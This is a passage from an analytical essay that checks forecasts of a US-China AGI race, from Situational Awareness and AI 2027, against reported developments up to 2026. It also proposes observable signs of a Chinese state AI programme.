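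In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner agreed with many of the doubters that China was not yet racing but, unlike them, expected it to start. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he thought China was not yet making an all-out effort to steal AGI research because it had not grasped what was coming. He expected the US and Chinese governments to "wake up" within a few years and devote massive resources to winning.

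In an abstract on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's website (2024), Aschenbrenner wrote that China "isn't at all out of the game yet". That claim held up, since R1 appeared seven months after his essay. His forecast that Beijing would wake up cannot be tested yet, because the "few years" he allowed have not clearly passed. The government has increased its support for AI, but not on the scale he described.

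Aschenbrenner's most precise forecast was that American labs would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. This is also untestable, because a successful theft may leave no public trace. American companies accused Chinese labs of collecting their models' answers, which is different from stealing research. Aschenbrenner also thought that without leaks, American companies would build a large lead because they no longer published their most important work. Chinese labs were only four to eight months behind on most tests in 2026, so either secrets had leaked or researchers could rediscover them. DeepSeek published GRPO before o1 came out, which suggests that researchers rediscovered at least some.

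Lawfare notes that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. This gave him an interest in persuading people that AGI was near, but less of an interest in any particular claim about China. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that his essay makes the dangerous world it describes more likely by presenting AI as a matter of national security. If that is right, scoring such a forecast would give an author credit for predicting a race that he or she helped to start.

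*AI 2027* is easier to score because it gives numbers. In the scenario, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. The government creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre for DeepCent, a fictional company.

| What the scenario expects in mid-2026 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | About 10% according to Epoch, and 9% to 14% according to ChinaTalk | Held |
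| Chinese chips are about three years behind | About four years behind in performance | Partly held |
| The best Chinese company is about six months behind | Four to eight months in most tests | Held |
| The government begins to nationalise AI research | No public sign of it | Failed |
| One project has almost 50% of China's AI computing power and gets over 80% of new chips | The largest known Huawei site has less than 5% | Failed |

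DeepSeek, the real company most like DeepCent, was due to get 16,000 Huawei chips, about 1% of the Ascend chips Epoch expected Huawei to make in 2026.

When China wakes up is less certain than the table suggests. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's authors, has the American government wake up in early 2027 and China "around the same time". If that date is right, it is too early to mark either of the last two forecasts as failed. But the scenario itself puts both the start of nationalisation and the zone under the heading "Mid 2026".

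The AI Futures Project said it was highly uncertain, but that its forecast up to the end of 2026 was much better grounded than the rest because it relied heavily on extending existing trends. The figures for computing power and the lag were close to what was later recorded. Nationalisation would have been a political decision, which trends in computing power do little to predict.

### The missile gap

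In the late 1950s, American defence officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. According to Obsolete, this supposed missile gap helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a massive military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

The claims of a Chinese Manhattan or Apollo project for AI were similar. They were confident and alarming and supported a call for spending, but came with little evidence. Lovely found an even closer parallel in November 2024, when OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the United States faced a "compute gap". If he meant that the United States was behind China, he was wrong, since it had about seven times as much computing power as China.

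The missile gap comparison works less well for Chinese models. Claims of a missile gap exaggerated what the Soviets had, while many Americans underestimated Chinese labs before R1. Outsiders can also test an open-weight model as soon as it comes out, but Americans in the 1950s had to wait for better intelligence about Soviet missiles.

A single count also couldn't settle what the Chinese government wants. A nuclear missile has few uses, but a data centre can both train a frontier model and run a shopping assistant. The missile count was accurate only for a time, because the Soviet Union built hundreds more in the 1960s. Similarly, good evidence that China had no AGI project in 2024 doesn't show that it would never start one.

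A programme that begins with a mistaken forecast can easily continue after the forecast is corrected. Gwern's comment in Obsolete draws a comparison with the original Manhattan Project, which the United States began in order to get the bomb before Hitler. Gwern argues that its leaders should have reconsidered once it was obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. Instead they finished the bomb, and other countries wanted one too.

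### Signs that would show a state race

In *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, Lovely based his test for a state race on the development zone in *AI 2027*. The figures in the first row below come from that scenario. The other thresholds are suggestions, and ordinary industrial policy should not be enough to cross them.

| Sign | Threshold | Position in late 2026 | Another possible explanation |
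|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated computing power | One project controls half of China's AI computing power or gets 80% of new chips | Far below | A large commercial data centre |
| Nationalised labs | The government merges leading labs or takes control of them | Not crossed | State funds investing for profit |
| Secrecy in place of open weights | On official orders, leading labs stop publishing their best models for six months | No sign by summer 2026 | Fear of hacking, or a wish to sell access |
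| Limits on researchers | The government moves researchers from rival labs into one project | Travel limits only | Preventing leaks and emigration |
| Censorship of AGI discussion | Censors consistently block foreign forecasts and Chinese debate about AGI | No sign of a general ban | Authors censoring themselves |

Concentrated computing power is the clearest sign of intent, because nobody would give half of a country's scarce chips to one project by accident. China also needs its chips for plenty of other work. Fortune (2026) reports that China processed 140 trillion tokens a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024.

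This test could still miss an AGI programme that needs fewer chips. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project involving a state research institute, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan. The project supplements large models with agents that learn from natural surroundings, an approach Beijing scientists proposed in 2021 as another way to reach AGI. CSET says there are plans to extend the project nationwide and that it could matter far more than DeepSeek's early work. If the government put most of its AI money into such projects, the share of chips in one place would be a poor test.

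There is little sign that China is nationalising its AI labs. MiniMax and Zhipu sold shares to the public in Hong Kong, and Forkast, a trade publication, says that DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027. A government about to absorb these companies would probably not let them go public first. But Forkast also mentions state-backed investors in DeepSeek, who could give officials influence without absorbing the company. In November 2026, USCC's *Research* page reported that China had set up a state-owned National Data Group, which gives the state a larger role in the data business but not control of the labs.

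Beijing has a reason to keep models open. USCC argues that open models reduce the computing power companies need to use AI, so Chinese factories can produce useful industrial data without the best chips. Labs might also stop publishing models for reasons other than a race. In one hypothetical scenario from ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, regulators respond to a Chinese model that is dangerously good at hacking by testing models for hacking ability, as well as forbidden political content, before allowing their release. Secrecy would therefore be much stronger evidence of a race if the labs also had to hand their models to a state project.

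China's limits on researchers come closest to the threshold. In *AI 2027*, researchers eventually move into secure housing beside the data centre. The real rules only restrict travel, and a government might impose them just to stop foreigners from hiring its engineers.

The reception of *AI 2027* in China gives some evidence about censorship. In April 2025, people there could open its website without special software. An article on two large news sites summarised its timeline but left out everything about China, which could reflect an official order or a cautious editor. Users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu openly discussed the rivalry with the United States in a thread that drew about 155,000 views. In 2026 Huxiu could still publish Liang's remarks to investors about AGI, so there was no general ban on discussing AGI.

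A single decision to tighten security could bring secrecy, travel limits and censorship at once, so these three signs together would be weaker evidence than they appear.

Bayes' rule also applies when a sign is absent. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a state race would have an 80% chance of producing a visible concentration of chips, and that there would be a 5% chance of seeing one without a state race. Someone who put the chance of a state race at 24% after R1, and then found no concentration, should lower it to about 6%. If the programme were small and secret, with only a 30% chance of being visible, the same absence would lower the figure only to 19%.
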